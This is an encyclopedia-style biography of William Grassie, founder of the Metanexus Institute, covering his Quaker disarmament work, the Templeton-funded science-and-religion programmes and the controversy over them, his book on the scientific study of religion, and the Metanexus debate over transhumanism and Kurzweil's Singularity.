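# William Grassie: Founder of the Metanexus Institute and Writer on Science and Religion

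## Activist, teacher and founder of the Metanexus Institute

William Grassie (born 1957) is an American scholar of religion and former peace activist who founded the Metanexus Institute, a Philadelphia organisation for exchange between religion and science. He writes about how the sciences should study religion, transhumanism (the movement to use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities far beyond their present limits), and the scientific history of the universe as a story that people of different faiths might share. He came to these subjects through disarmament campaigning and university teaching. For most of a decade he ran an organisation that distributed large sums for one donor, the John Templeton Foundation.

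Most published biographies of Grassie are contributor's notes, and their wording is so similar that they probably come from him or his institute. A court opinion, a student newspaper and a university press office independently confirm parts of these biographies.

### From the nuclear freeze to Temple University

Grassie earned a degree in political science at Middlebury College in Vermont in 1979, after a year at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, according to the curriculum vitae on Bogoslov.ru, a Russian theological website. He then worked for ten years on nuclear disarmament, citizen diplomacy and community organising in Washington, Jerusalem, Philadelphia and West Berlin, according to *William Grassie*, a note on the intellectual forum Edge. Much of this work was for Quaker organisations. Grassie is a member of the Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, who have a long tradition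 of pacifism.

His main cause was the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaigner Randall Forsberg put the idea to American peace groups in 1979, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. *Professor William Grassie*, a profile published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, credits Grassie with helping to found the national campaign and with organising in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. By June 1982 he was a director of the Pennsylvania campaign. Later that year he moved to West Berlin, where he ran a programme for American volunteers, and in June 1983 he spoke at Krefeld for the Philadelphia freeze movement. Back in Philadelphia he supported Quaker outreach to the Soviet Union, and in 1988 he organised the 300th anniversary of the Germantown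 protest, an early Quaker petition against slavery.

By 1986 Grassie was working for the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, a regional body of about 13,000 Quakers, and had refused on religious grounds to pay the military share of his taxes for 1981 and 1982. The Internal Revenue Service ordered the Yearly Meeting to hand over $1,276.90 from his salary. It refused, citing its policy since 1975 of never coercing its employees' consciences, and the government sued in 1988. District Judge Shapiro (1990), in *United States v. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of the Religious Society of Friends*, enforced the levy. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had ruled in *Employment Division v. Smith* that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies to everyone, and the judge held that the tax statute was such a law. The judge called the result ironic, because William Penn had settled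 the Quakers there for the sake of religious liberty, and denied the government's request for a 50 per cent penalty because the Quakers had had a reasonable case under the law as it stood in 1986.

Grassie was by then a graduate student in religion at Temple University in Philadelphia, where he taught introductory courses from 1989. He earned a master's degree in 1991 and a doctorate in 1994, with a dissertation on the epic of evolution as a creation story. He was then an assistant professor for about five years in Temple's Intellectual Heritage Program, a two-semester Great Books course required for all undergraduates. In autumn 1994 he reported on an experiment with email and class mailing lists in his teaching, and he later edited a website of more than 400 documents for the programme. He also held visiting posts at the University of Pennsylvania and Swarthmore College.

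### Science and religion as a funded field

During the 1990s the conversation between scientists and religious thinkers became an organised field, with courses, workshops, prizes and lecture series. John Templeton (1912–2008), who had made a fortune in mutual funds, paid for much of it through the foundation he set up in 1987. Templeton thought that religion had stood still while science advanced, and that believers should question and test their beliefs as scientists do. In Jordan's reading, in *The theological significance of the history of science*, he also had a theological reason. He was convinced that recent science, with its picture of nature as complex, unpredictable and creative, was leading people towards the right understanding of God's relationship to the world.

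The foundation first funded teaching, through a Science and Religion Course Program that offered workshops for professors and prizes for new courses. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS), which ran the programme from 1998, says it produced hundreds of courses. Other grants paid for public meetings. Christianity Today's *Science and the Spiritual Quest* (2001) reported that one of these, at Harvard in October 2001, brought together scientists and representatives of several religions as part of a standing dialogue at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The foundation also paid for research on subjects that few other funders would support. After it launched an initiative on forgiveness in 1997, the number of articles on the subject in psychology journals rose from fewer than fifty a year to nearly 250 in 2008, according to an investigation for The Nation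 by Type Investigations (2010). In *The Templeton Foundation* (2006), the science writer John Horgan put the foundation's total spending by spring 2006 at more than $250 million, with annual outlays of $60 million for over 300 projects.

Grassie entered the field in 1995, when he went to the first conference of the course programme, in Tallahassee, and won a grant to teach at the University of Pennsylvania. His course there, "Science and the Sacred", had a website, a class mailing list and a series of public lectures. Metanexus later did much the same on a larger scale.

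### The founding of the institute

In 1997, while still at Temple, Grassie started the Meta-List, a moderated email list on science and religion. It began with 600 subscribers and soon had several thousand, according to the Metanexus Institute's *History*. The next year he and four members of the Pennsylvania faculty, Andrew Newberg, Solomon Katz, Peter Dodson and Stephen Dunning, incorporated the Philadelphia Center for Religion and Science. The centre became the Metanexus Institute in 2000. Grassie had coined the name from a Greek prefix and a Latin noun to mean "transcending and transformational networks".

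Accounts of the founding date differ, mostly because the institute now dates itself from the list, which began in 1997. Grassie told the institute's 2006 conference that it dated from 1998, when it was incorporated, and that is the better date for the organisation. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, gives 1999, which may be when the tax authorities recognised the institute as a charity.

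The early operation was small. In March 1999 The Daily Pennsylvanian (1999), the university's student newspaper, reported on a talk that Grassie gave to about 20 people. He showed them the websites of like-minded organisations, then described four ways science and religion can relate: conflict, contrast, contact and confirmation. He told the audience to take science "with a grain of salt" and to be just as critical of religion. Some listeners argued with him afterwards.

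### Programmes, money and scale

In 2000, a Templeton grant paid to turn the Meta-List into a website, and larger sums followed. Metanexus became an intermediary, taking on a programme for the foundation, publishing a call for proposals and distributing the money to universities and local groups. The institute reported the sums below.

| Year | Programme | Sum | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
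| 2000 | Local Societies Initiative | $5.1 million | About 200 discussion groups worldwide |
| 2001 | Templeton Research Lectures | $800,000 | Lecture series and research groups at universities |
| 2002 | Expansion grant | $3 million | The institute's own growth |
| 2003 | Spiritual Transformation Scientific Research Project | $3.3 million | 24 research grants, with conferences, on the causes of spiritual change in people and groups |
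| 2004 | Spiritual Capital Research Program | $3.75 million | Research on the economic and social effects of religion |
| 2004 | Templeton Research Lectures, renewed | $4.8 million | Further lecture series |
| 2005 | Templeton Advanced Research Project | $5.79 million | New research designs for the study of religion |
| 2007 | Metanexus Global Network Initiative | $8.9 million | University groups and the annual conference |

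Together these come to about $35 million over eight years. The figures are announced budgets rather than audited spending, but recipients confirm that they received money. In March 2005 a centre for the study of religion in Nashville won a Research Lectures grant of at least $270,000 over three years, according to Vanderbilt University's *Major grant to help fund Vanderbilt research on science and religion* (2005). The grant required the centre to name a fellow each year to lecture and write a book. Arizona State University won a similar grant for work on transhumanism.

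The local societies had much smaller budgets, averaging about $25,000 each if $5.1 million is divided among 200 groups. One was the Hyde Park Religion and Science Society in Chicago, which had three years of Metanexus support, according to the newsletter of the city's Zygon Center for Religion and Science. Grassie counted more than eleven thousand members in forty countries by 2007. That year's Global Network Initiative was to add up to 75 new groups at universities, with three-year grants averaging $30,000 and another $750,000 to encourage the universities to match the money. It also set aside $1.5 million for the best existing societies and $1.66 million for the annual conference.

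That conference met at Haverford College from 2000 to 2002 and at the University of Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2007, then moved to Madrid in 2008 and to Arizona State University in 2009. In 2006 delegates from more than forty countries heard some 100 papers. Closer to Truth's *William Grassie*, a profile for a television series on science and philosophy, reports that at its peak the institute had a staff of seventeen and worked with over 400 partners at universities in 45 countries. The partner count, too, almost certainly comes from Grassie or the institute, and neither defines "partner". Earlier versions of his biography referred to 300 projects in 36 countries.

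The website doubled as a journal, with Grassie as executive editor. It published essays, reviews and conference papers, for some years under the name Global Spiral, and put out special issues on transhumanism in 2008 and 2009. The subscriber counts are consistent with one another, rising from 6,000 to 8,000 in successive biographical notes and to more than 9,000 in a later one, Counterbalance's *William Grassie*. The web traffic figures conflict. Grassie told the 2006 conference that the site had some 370,000 page views a month. His farewell address a year later, in *Metanexus 2007* (Grassie, 2008), gave 3.2 million for all of 2006, or about 270,000 a month, and a 2007 speaker's note on the Metanexus Institute website gives 180,000. The readership was clearly large for a specialist journal, but no single figure is very reliable.

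### The objection to Templeton money

In 2005 the physicist Sean Carroll turned down an invitation from Metanexus because of its funder. The institute was organising Amazing Light, a conference in Berkeley in honour of Charles Townes, a physicist who had shared the Nobel Prize for work behind the laser and had just won the Templeton Prize. It had asked Carroll to review the evidence on dark matter and dark energy. In *Purity of essence* (2005), Carroll agreed that the programme was all science and had nothing to do with religion. He (gave) up the $2,000 fee because he thought the foundation's whole purpose was, in words that Horgan quotes, to "blur the line between straightforward science and explicitly religious activity".

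On this argument, the quality of the physics is no defence, because it gives the rest credibility. The conference went ahead that autumn without Carroll. Horgan counted 16 Nobel laureates among the speakers, while the institute counts 18 and lists the event under 2006. Carroll still held his view in *On Templeton* (2013), where he acknowledged that the foundation paid for plenty of cosmology and philosophy that interested him, but regretted that it also promoted the idea that science and religion are gradually reconciling.

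Other critics worried about how the money affected the people who took it. For *Religion* (2011), an article in the journal Nature, Waldrop asked the chemist Harry Kroto and the biologist Jerry Coyne, among others, why the foundation made so many researchers uneasy. Coyne reproduced their remarks in a blog post, *Nature on Templeton* (2011). Kroto called the grants a waste, and Coyne thought they tempted scientists into work that was not worth doing. Horgan, who had taken a Templeton fellowship himself, wrote that several scientists at a 2003 conference told him privately that they had not challenged the religious speakers for fear of offending them and their hosts. At his own fellowship seminar in Cambridge, Richard Dawkins was the only one of 18 speakers to call religion incompatible with science. The journalist Sunny Bains, working for a secularist group, alleged cronyism, saying that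 more than half of the last dozen Templeton Prize winners had ties to the foundation beforehand and that members of its boards did well in obtaining grants. Bains's findings, as Type Investigations reports them, do not mention Grassie, but he sat on the foundation's advisory board from 2000 to 2007, the same years in which his institute won its large programmes.

The foundation replied that its projects went through careful peer review and that its partners were leading institutions. It had earlier paid for books by some theorists of intelligent design, the claim that life is too complex to have arisen without a designer, but it later refused proposals on the subject. It also announced that a major study had found no medical benefit from praying for the sick. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a grant-holder with no religious belief, said the money came with no coercion.

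Grassie, by contrast, never denied that the money had a religious aim. In his farewell address, he said that the foundation's recently adopted slogan, "Supporting Science", was all very well, but that Templeton had really charged everyone with transforming all religions for the benefit of humanity. He expected religion to benefit most, because the sciences were already doing well enough. He agreed with much of what Dawkins and the other New Atheists said about intolerance and superstition, and wanted to recruit them as a "loyal opposition". He had told the 2006 conference that Metanexus's programmes did not assume "that we possess truths at the outset". In the same speech, he asked whether the processes that produced human beings might carry God's purpose.

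This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that Templeton money protects religion as it stands. It does not answer Carroll's objection, because reforming religion with the help of science is the joint enterprise he did not want his name on. Jordan's account of Templeton's motives supports Carroll's view of the aim. The critics have less evidence that the money biases results. The prayer study's findings were contrary to what a religious funder might have hoped for, and Horgan's evidence concerns what people left unsaid at meetings rather than what they published.

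### A change of director and a shrinking budget

Grassie gave up the executive directorship in 2007. He wanted to teach science through the history of nature, from the origin of the universe to human culture, but Metanexus had failed to raise money for this curriculum. He said he decided to start teaching instead of talking about it. Eric Weislogel succeeded him. Grassie spent 2007–2008 in Sri Lanka on a Fulbright fellowship, attached to the Buddhist studies department of the University of Peradeniya. He taught an introduction to science and religion there and a course on the scientific study of religion, the subject of his 2010 book. Weislogel resigned in 2008. Grassie, who had stayed on the board, returned as acting executive director in 2009 and remained on the staff until June 2014.

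The institute was shrinking when he returned. In 2011 it closed its Philadelphia office and moved to New York, where it held salons in living rooms and took up Big History, the teaching of cosmic, geological, biological and human history as one continuous account. It planned a large public event on Big History for 2013 but lacked the money and held a luncheon at the Harvard Club instead. Visitors to its website fell from 1.2 million in 2006 to 144,000 in 2014. For 2016 the institute reported total revenue of $28,249 and total assets of $8,827. In its 2020 to 2022 fiscal years it filed only the electronic postcard that the tax authorities accept from very small charities, and Cause IQ classes it as "partially liquidated".

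The institute's only explanation, in a newer version of its *History*, is that "funding structures shifted" and the large programmes wound down. The foundation was not short of money. In 2010 it was giving away about $70 million a year and expected its assets to more than double as Templeton's estate was settled. But its leadership had changed. Templeton had died in July 2008, his son Jack was in charge, and in May 2009 the foundation dismissed Charles Harper, who had shaped most of its science-and-religion programmes as executive director since 1996. Metanexus had depended on that circle, and most likely its grants ran out and nobody renewed them, though neither side appears to have said so in public.

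Gregory Hansell is now the institute's executive director. He was its managing director for communications and technology in the Templeton years, and in his 2007 address Grassie credited him with most of the work behind the scenes. Under Hansell, the Metanexus Institute describes itself as "an experiment in new ways of being human" and has dropped the idea that any single shared story, including Big History, will serve everyone. According to the institute's *Strategic Vision*, the present board grew out of a reading group that discussed James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games* during the Covid pandemic. The plan for the first twelve months consists of essays, salons, a pilot scheme for fellows and a retreat, with the search for donors left to the last quarter.

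## His case for studying religion scientifically

The Metanexus grant programmes paid for hundreds of studies of religion. Grassie became convinced that the research was worthwhile but that many of the researchers overstated what it showed. He explained why in *The New Sciences of Religion*, a 2008 essay in the journal Zygon, and in a book of the same name, which Palgrave Macmillan published in November 2010. He wants scientists to study religion with every method they have and believers to welcome the results.

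Friedrich Max Müller, a German-born Oxford professor, proposed a "science of religion" as early as 1872. Most of the founders of social science had a low opinion of religion, which Grassie traces to the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857), who thought science would replace religion as societies advanced. Karl Marx explained religion as a product of the economic system, and Sigmund Freud explained belief in God as an adult's wish for a protective parent. Grassie sees Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as Comte's heirs. He calls their outlook scientism, meaning the use of science as a substitute for religion, and he grew up with it. In the book's introduction he recalls a childhood among research chemists in Wilmington, Delaware, and a Unitarian minister who never mentioned God in a sermon. He came to believe that religion was "a crutch", but now describes himself as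 an apostate from scientism.

### Explaining religion from the outside in

Grassie works in two stages. He first uses the sciences to explain religion, without assuming that any religion is true or false, an approach he calls "outside in." He then asks what in religion may be true once people reinterpret it in light of science, which he calls "bottom up."

He calls his method non-reductive functionalism, a term he adapted from David Chalmers's philosophy of mind. It is functionalist because he thinks religions persist partly by serving human purposes, and non-reductive because he thinks no single science can account for them. Grassie accepts that scientists take things apart to see how they work, but he objects to reductionism, the view that a scientific explanation leaves nothing further to explain. In his example of a Bach cantata, a chemist could analyse the paper and ink, a neuroscientist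 the listeners' brains and a historian Bach's life and beliefs. Their accounts conflict only if one of these scholars insists that the others have nothing to add.

The first of his two main theses is that religion can be functional or dysfunctional depending on the context, and that its effects can differ between individuals and groups. In the chapter on economics, for example, Grassie writes that the stricter a religious group is, the more its members tend to gain from belonging, but also that people who leave some religions face ostracism or even death. The institute's page on the book states the thesis in almost the same terms as he does. The thesis is hard to dispute, and it matters mainly as a rule for research, because it stops anyone from deciding in advance whether religion does good or harm.

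Economists treat religions as firms competing for customers. Gary Becker of the University of Chicago argued that competition keeps religion lively, as in the United States, while monopoly lets it decline, as in Western Europe. Historical research on missionaries also suggests that competition helps, since Catholics and Protestants provided better schools and hospitals where they competed. The sociologist Rodney Stark used rational choice theory, which assumes that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, to explain the rapid rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire. Grassie finds all this useful but doubts that many people choose a religion this way. Most inherit one from their parents, and those who leave it tend to return when they have children.

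Biologists and anthropologists disagree about how to apply evolution to religion. Grassie's essay distinguishes four schools:

- The anthropologist Pascal Boyer treats religion as a by-product. Early humans survived by suspecting that things around them might be alive and hungry, and the same habit of mind led them to see gods and spirits behind natural forces.
- Dawkins and Dennett think that ideas, or "memes", copy themselves from brain to brain whether or not they help the people who hold them. Dawkins compares religion to the smallpox virus.
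- The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks that religions spread because they made groups more cohesive and helped them to outcompete other groups, even if the stories were untrue.
- Others hold that culture has partly escaped biology. People pass on what they have learned to those who are not their descendants, so survival and reproduction cannot fully explain either religion or science.

Grassie thinks that each may be partly right, and that none accounts for what a religious experience is like to the person having it.

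Medical researchers have found that churchgoers live longer, perhaps by up to seven years. Grassie asks whether the cause is worship itself, or the company and healthier habits that come with it. He also wonders whether Muslims who pray five times a day should then live even longer. He does think attitudes and rituals can affect health through the nervous, hormonal and immune systems, and he wants doctors to take placebos more seriously.

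One weakness of his survey is its definition of religion. Grassie favours the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's definition of a religion as a system of symbols that gives people lasting moods and motivations by making a certain picture of the world seem real. He admits that this could include baseball, or his daughter's violin classes. Such a broad definition also makes one of his own claims hard to test. He considers the theory that modern societies become secular "patently wrong", yet he accepts Becker's point that religion has declined in Western Europe. In a note to the economics chapter, he suggests that the religious impulse there now takes the form of Communism and environmentalism, but if these count as religion, no country could ever lose its religion.

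### Religious experience in the scanner

The neuroscience of religious experience shows how the two stages fit together. Grassie described the main studies in *The Neurosciences of Religion*, a lecture in Sri Lanka that became a chapter of the book. In the 1950s the surgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the right temporal lobes of conscious patients during surgery, and they heard voices and saw apparitions. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran studied patients with epilepsy in the left temporal lobe, who often have religious visions during seizures. He speculated that Saint Paul and Muhammad had the same condition.

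The study closest to Grassie's argument was by Andrew Newberg, a co-founder of Metanexus, and Eugene d'Aquili. They used single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) to scan eight American Buddhists trained in Tibetan meditation and three Franciscan nuns. SPECT suits prayer because the subject need not be in the scanner at the time. A person meditates in a quiet room with a drip in one arm. At the peak of the experience, a radioactive tracer enters the blood and settles where the brain is most active, and the scanner records the pattern some minutes later. Newberg and d'Aquili found more activity than usual in the prefrontal cortex and less in the posterior superior parietal lobe, which helps people keep track of their bodies in space. They suggested that the lower parietal activity produces the feeling of being at one with everything. They also speculated that evolution had equipped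 humans to connect with a universal reality.

Grassie accepts that religious experiences have measurable counterparts in the brain, and hopes the research will help tell healthy religion from illness. But in the published chapter he doubts that the results apply to religion in general. Researchers mostly scan people who are meditating, because little else is practical in a hospital radiology department. Grassie lists ten kinds of religious experience, including visions, moral compulsion and ecstatic group prayer, and sees no reason to assume they look alike in the brain, a question that a sample of eleven contemplatives cannot settle. The neuroscientist McNamara, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Religious Experience*, is more hopeful about the field, but he too thinks its special contribution depends on whether religious experience reliably goes with a consistent pattern in the brain.

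Grassie also calls it "philosophically bogus" to prove or disprove God by studying somebody's brain. By scanning a physicist at work on equations, we could learn about the physicist's brain, but not whether the physics was true. He also imagines researchers stopping a match to scan the Sri Lankan batsman Sanath Jayasuriya, and understanding cricket no better afterward. If Paul did have epilepsy, Grassie says, God may have chosen to use it.

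This is a good answer to anyone who takes a brain scan as a disproof, and it applies equally to Newberg's speculation. It does much less to support the religious experience itself. Buddhists and Franciscans have no agreed test of what they sensed, while physicists can check their equations with repeatable experiments. If the same brain activity would produce a vision whether or not God existed, the vision is poor evidence for God.

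### From the bottom up

In the second stage, Grassie asks what might be true after all. He begins with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's argument that if the motions of atoms wholly determine a person's thoughts, that person has no reason to think them true, including the thought that brains consist of atoms. Grassie concludes that mind is emergent, meaning it depends on the brain but has properties nobody could predict from the parts. For example, water has surface tension, though a single molecule does not.

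In the chapter on God, Grassie argues that science is a human activity that brain chemistry and the struggle to reproduce cannot fully explain, and that its existence is evidence of something transcendent, which he calls "God-by-whatever-name". He considers this inference from the evidence plausible and perhaps probable, but not provable. He thinks science cannot take anyone further, to Allah or Christ or the Buddha nature. On this view, the meditators and the nuns may have been in touch with the same reality, though no scan could show it.

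These steps are weaker than the ones in the first stage. A thought can have a physical cause and still be sound, just as a calculator runs on electricity and gets its sums right. Emergence is a good reason to study religion at several levels, but an emergent property such as surface tension is not a sign of God, and Grassie warns readers not to conclude that a surprising universe is a supernatural one. In the same chapter he also writes that any God whom science could discover or disprove "simply would not be God", but then offers science as evidence for God.

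### The reductionists' case

Scholars of religion were arguing about reductionism well before the New Atheists. Griffin (2000), in *Religious Experience, Naturalism, and the Social Scientific Study of Religion*, describes how Robert Segal contrasted the social scientist's approach with the approach of "religionists", who defend the truth of religion. Ramachandran stated a neurological form of reductionism bluntly at a 2006 conference: "God may be the ultimate confabulation of the Left Hemisphere of the brain". The biologist E. O. Wilson expected the contest to end in "the secularization of the human epic and of religion itself".

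The philosopher John Worrall's objection is harder to answer, because it does not depend on any theory of where religion came from. In *Does Science Discredit Religion?*, a debate with Del Ratzsch, Worrall argues that science requires evidence for beliefs and religion does not, so a properly scientific person cannot be religious. Ratzsch replies that the relationship between science and religion is much less clear.

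Grassie answers that reductionists should apply their method to themselves, since if biology explains religion away, it should explain science away too. This repeats the argument about the physicist's brain and has the same limits. He also distinguishes belief, which means holding propositions to be true, from faith, which concerns questions without answers and requires doubt. This distinction would meet Worrall's objection if Grassie claimed only faith, but his inference to God is a belief and needs evidence like any other.

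He also attacks the critics' motives. He compares some New Atheists to a Victorian anthropologist who theorises about a tribe from an armchair and hopes it will die out, and he asks how anyone could devote years to studying something they detest. But virologists studied smallpox to get rid of it, and that aim didn't make their work worse. The complaint that Dawkins and Dennett don't know religion well enough is fairer, but it would need evidence in each case.

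Dawkins might not object to Grassie's God, who has no name or revelation. *Undefining religion*, on Evolving Thoughts, quotes a passage from *The God Delusion* in which Dawkins excludes Einstein's God from his criticism and writes, "I am talking only about supernatural gods". But many believers would not recognise Grassie's God as the one they worship.

### Does science leave the core of religion alone?

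Grassie's second main thesis is that science changes how believers interpret their religion but poses no fundamental challenge to its core commitments. In the essay's abstract, he writes that science "affects only interpretative strategies."

The thesis fails for some religions that make factual claims about nature. Grassie agrees that certain readings of Genesis are "just wrong" and that Young Earth creationists, who think the planet is only thousands of years old, are factually mistaken. He treats this as a matter of interpretation, but a creationist would say that he has given up the core of the religion.

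Miracles are more difficult. No laboratory can test a single event in first-century Palestine, and Grassie is right that science cannot rule out a revelation. But historians can weaken the evidence for one, and he accepts much of their criticism. Philip Hefner (2010), reviewing *The New Sciences of Religion*, quotes a passage in which Grassie calls the editing of the Bible "an intellectual fraud by contemporary standards" and denies that it is an accurate history of early Christianity. Paul told the Corinthians that their faith was futile if Christ had not risen. For Christians who agree, the resurrection is both a core commitment and a claim about a historical event.

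Believers disagree about how much they can concede. The Catholic philosopher Michael Dummett wanted it made clear that some New Testament critics' historical views were "incompatible with the Catholic faith", according to *On New Testament Scholarship and the Integrity of Faith*. John Collins rejected Dummett's claim to speak for ordinary believers. Norbert Samuelson, a professor of Jewish studies who endorsed Grassie's book, said its argument strengthened his commitment to Judaism.

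Grassie's starting point raises a further problem. He sees three possibilities: all religions are badly mistaken, one is true and the rest inferior, or all are partly true. He starts from the third, which contradicts anyone whose core belief is that only one religion is true. His main reason is that religions could hardly have lasted, or inspired such commitment, without corresponding to something real. But several of the theories he surveys, as well as his own functionalism, explain how religions could last without being true.

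The thesis therefore works for people whose religion rests on hope, practice or a God beyond description, but not for those whose faith depends on particular facts, unless "core" means whatever science does not contradict. Grassie partly concedes this when he says that believers must abandon "mythological literalism". In the closing chapter he calls the whole argument "inconclusive, perhaps disappointing", though he still expects the sciences to lead people back to religion in new ways.

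### Reviews and a companion volume

Hefner, an emeritus professor of theology in Chicago, knew of no comparable book with such a broad view of the field. He thought it gave too little attention to the cognitive science of religion, and found it strange that some of that field's leading figures appeared under "Pragmatism" in a chapter on the old sciences. He also called the passage on biblical fraud "wooden and unhelpful", because scholars who study how the Bible was put together also recover the older traditions behind the text. Hefner dismissed these criticisms as nitpicking, but they are substantial. He was not a detached reviewer, since he had edited Zygon, which published both the essay and the review, and he wrote an endorsement for the book. Joseph Bracken (2012) reviewed the book for the Journal of Ecumenical Studies. The publisher quotes the European Society for the Study of Science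 and Theology praising Grassie's balance, and the International Journal in Philosophy and Theology praising the book's readability.

In 2010, Grassie also collected some of his essays on science and religion in *Politics by Other Means*, which he published through his own Metanexus Institute. The Palgrave book remains the fuller statement of his method. That year the institute also published two volumes he edited, one on methods for studying religion and the other, co-edited with Gregory Hansell, on transhumanism and its critics.

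## His part in the debate over transhumanism

The volume on transhumanism that Grassie edited with Hansell grew out of a dispute in Metanexus's journal. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for his hope that humanity would deliberately transcend itself. Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls the movement "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment" and says only that applied science may make people healthier and more capable. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology includes a prediction in its definition, saying that transhumanists expect accelerating technology to produce an enhanced, computational successor to present-day humans. Much of the dispute is about this difference, because a person can want a longer life and a better memory without believing that either is coming.

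The boldest such prediction is the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond present understanding. Its best-known proponent is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they overlook exponential growth, and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he dated the event to 2045. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he also thinks that anyone alive in 2029 will still be alive five centuries later, and that he can resurrect his father. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes a later passage in which he repeats the 2045 date: "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045." In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a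 black hole, which outsiders can hardly see past. He does not mean that anything will become infinite.

### From Haraway's cyborg to Arizona

Grassie came to the subject through feminist philosophy. *Donna Haraway's Metatheory of Science and Religion* (Grassie, 1996) examined two essays by Haraway, a biologist and historian of science. One was "A Cyborg Manifesto", which began as papers in 1983 and 1984. At that time NATO was deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Grassie was speaking for the nuclear freeze. Haraway argued that three boundaries had broken down: between humans and animals, between living things and machines, and between the physical and the nonphysical. In this view, people who depend on machines are cyborgs, part organism and part device. Metanexus' *Eating Well Together*, a later essay on Haraway, gives wheelchairs, eyeglasses, cars and computers as examples of such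 machines.

Haraway wanted the political left to make use of this mixture instead of mourning a lost natural self. Grassie called the manifesto "a serious joke", but he kept its central idea, that humans have already become something else. He also liked Haraway's account of knowledge as "situated", meaning that everyone observes from a particular place in society and is responsible for what they claim to see. He concluded that religions belong in the argument about nature and technology, although Haraway distrusted religion and had not meant to include them.

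In 2003–2004 Grassie held a humanities fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania to work on a book about evolution and religion. According to the university's notice of the fellowship, he planned to treat cultural evolution as Lamarckian, meaning that people pass on what they acquire during their lifetimes. He thought that existing moral systems could not deal with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He planned to end the book by predicting that faith would gain power in the twenty-first century because people would need help living with uncertainty about their future. He was later skeptical of other people's forecasts about technology.

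Metanexus was also publishing and funding work on the same questions. It ran a month of columns on cyborgs and artificial intelligence, and Kluchin's *The Cyborg and the Golem* opened the series with the Jewish legend of a creature that a human being makes from dust. In 2006 it gave Arizona State University a Templeton-funded lecture grant for a three-year project on transhumanism. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian who sat on the institute's academic board, ran the project and described it in *Engaging Transhumanism*, her introduction to the resulting special issue. In the first year, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that evolution had built the human mind for specific tasks, so human nature is much less malleable than transhumanists suppose. The faculty seminar then agreed to concentrate on transhumanism as a social movement, and spent the second year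 on its cultural and political aspects.

Five speakers at a workshop in April 2008 wrote the special issue, which the Global Spiral published that June. They were two philosophers, a literary critic, a sociologist of science and a theologian. Tirosh-Samuelson accused transhumanists of ridiculing their critics and promised to avoid that style. The transhumanists felt that the issue had misrepresented them, and the institute concedes in its introduction to the later book that the issue was "uniformly critical". In February 2009 the journal gave them a second issue, with the designer Natasha Vita-More as guest editor. One contributor, Max More, complained in *True Transhumanism* that the philosopher Don Ihde had mentioned only three transhumanists and cited no specific work by any of them.

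### Ted Peters and Russell Blackford

Peters, a Lutheran theologian, had closed the issue critical of transhumanism by distinguishing two kinds of future. What he calls *futurum* grows out of the present, while *adventus* arrives only when God brings it about. Transhumanists rely on *futurum*, so in Peters's view they must believe that progress is built into nature and culture. He thinks this naive because people tend to turn good things to evil ends, as with the computer virus. In *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?*, a Polish review of the later book, Szymański also reports a fear that posthumans might use their new powers to tyrannise everyone else. Peters did not want to stop research in genetics or nanotechnology, but he wanted researchers to watch for misuse. He also denied that technology could bring about a transformation that requires divine grace.

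Blackford, an Australian philosopher and outspoken atheist, replied in *Trite Truths About Technology*. He agreed that transhumanists expect the future to come out of the present by natural causes, but pointed out that such a future could just as well be dreadful. He argued that people expect change because it has been happening for three or four centuries, and that they need no doctrine of progress to expect it. He then listed six truths that he thought nobody would deny, including that inventions involve trade-offs, implants wear out, predictions about technology are unreliable, and some people will use new tools out of spite. He also argued that most computer users do not write viruses and that ordinary self-interest is not a sin.

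Peters and Blackford also disagreed about whether churches would obstruct transhumanism. Peters quoted Isaiah and Revelation, where God promises to make things new, to argue that Christianity welcomes change. Blackford replied by citing the Catholic ban on contraception and earlier religious opposition to anaesthetics. He said the issue was which believers have political influence, whatever the correct theology may be.

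Blackford makes the better argument about progress. His answer on malice is less convincing, because a few people can do enormous harm if the technology is powerful enough. Even his ally Mark Walker, a transhumanist, feared that amateurs would misuse genetic engineering, perhaps for terrorism, and thought that present-day humans could not control the danger, as the Czech reviewer Žáčková explains. Walker wanted to create posthumans who could control it. Peters would hardly accept that solution, but he and Walker saw much the same problem.

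Blackford also complained that Peters had put together a composite from Kurzweil and the writer Simon Young, neither of whom speaks for the movement. This objection may clear transhumanism in general, but it doesn't defend Kurzweil, whom Grassie chose to criticise.

### The closing essay

Both reviewers date the book, *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*, to 2011. It has sixteen essays: a historical overview, six by advocates, three pairs in which a critic and a transhumanist argue, and three more by critics. The editors put the advocates first, partly reversing the order in the journal, but the last essay is still by a critic, who was one of the editors. Žáčková thought the direct confrontation between the two camps made the book unique. She was less impressed by some of the contents, and described the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's short piece as closer to publicity than to an essay. Szymański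 also praised the exchanges and welcomed the warning against too much enthusiasm.

In the last essay, "Millennialism at the Singularity", Grassie asks whether more computing power would deliver what Kurzweil promises. Szymański gives the fullest account of Grassie's objections. One is that computing power is not the same as knowing how to solve a problem, so a faster machine may still find no answer. Another is that people do not get better at writing or using software just because chips improve. Grassie also argues that the more data a system takes in, the more time and power it needs to process them.

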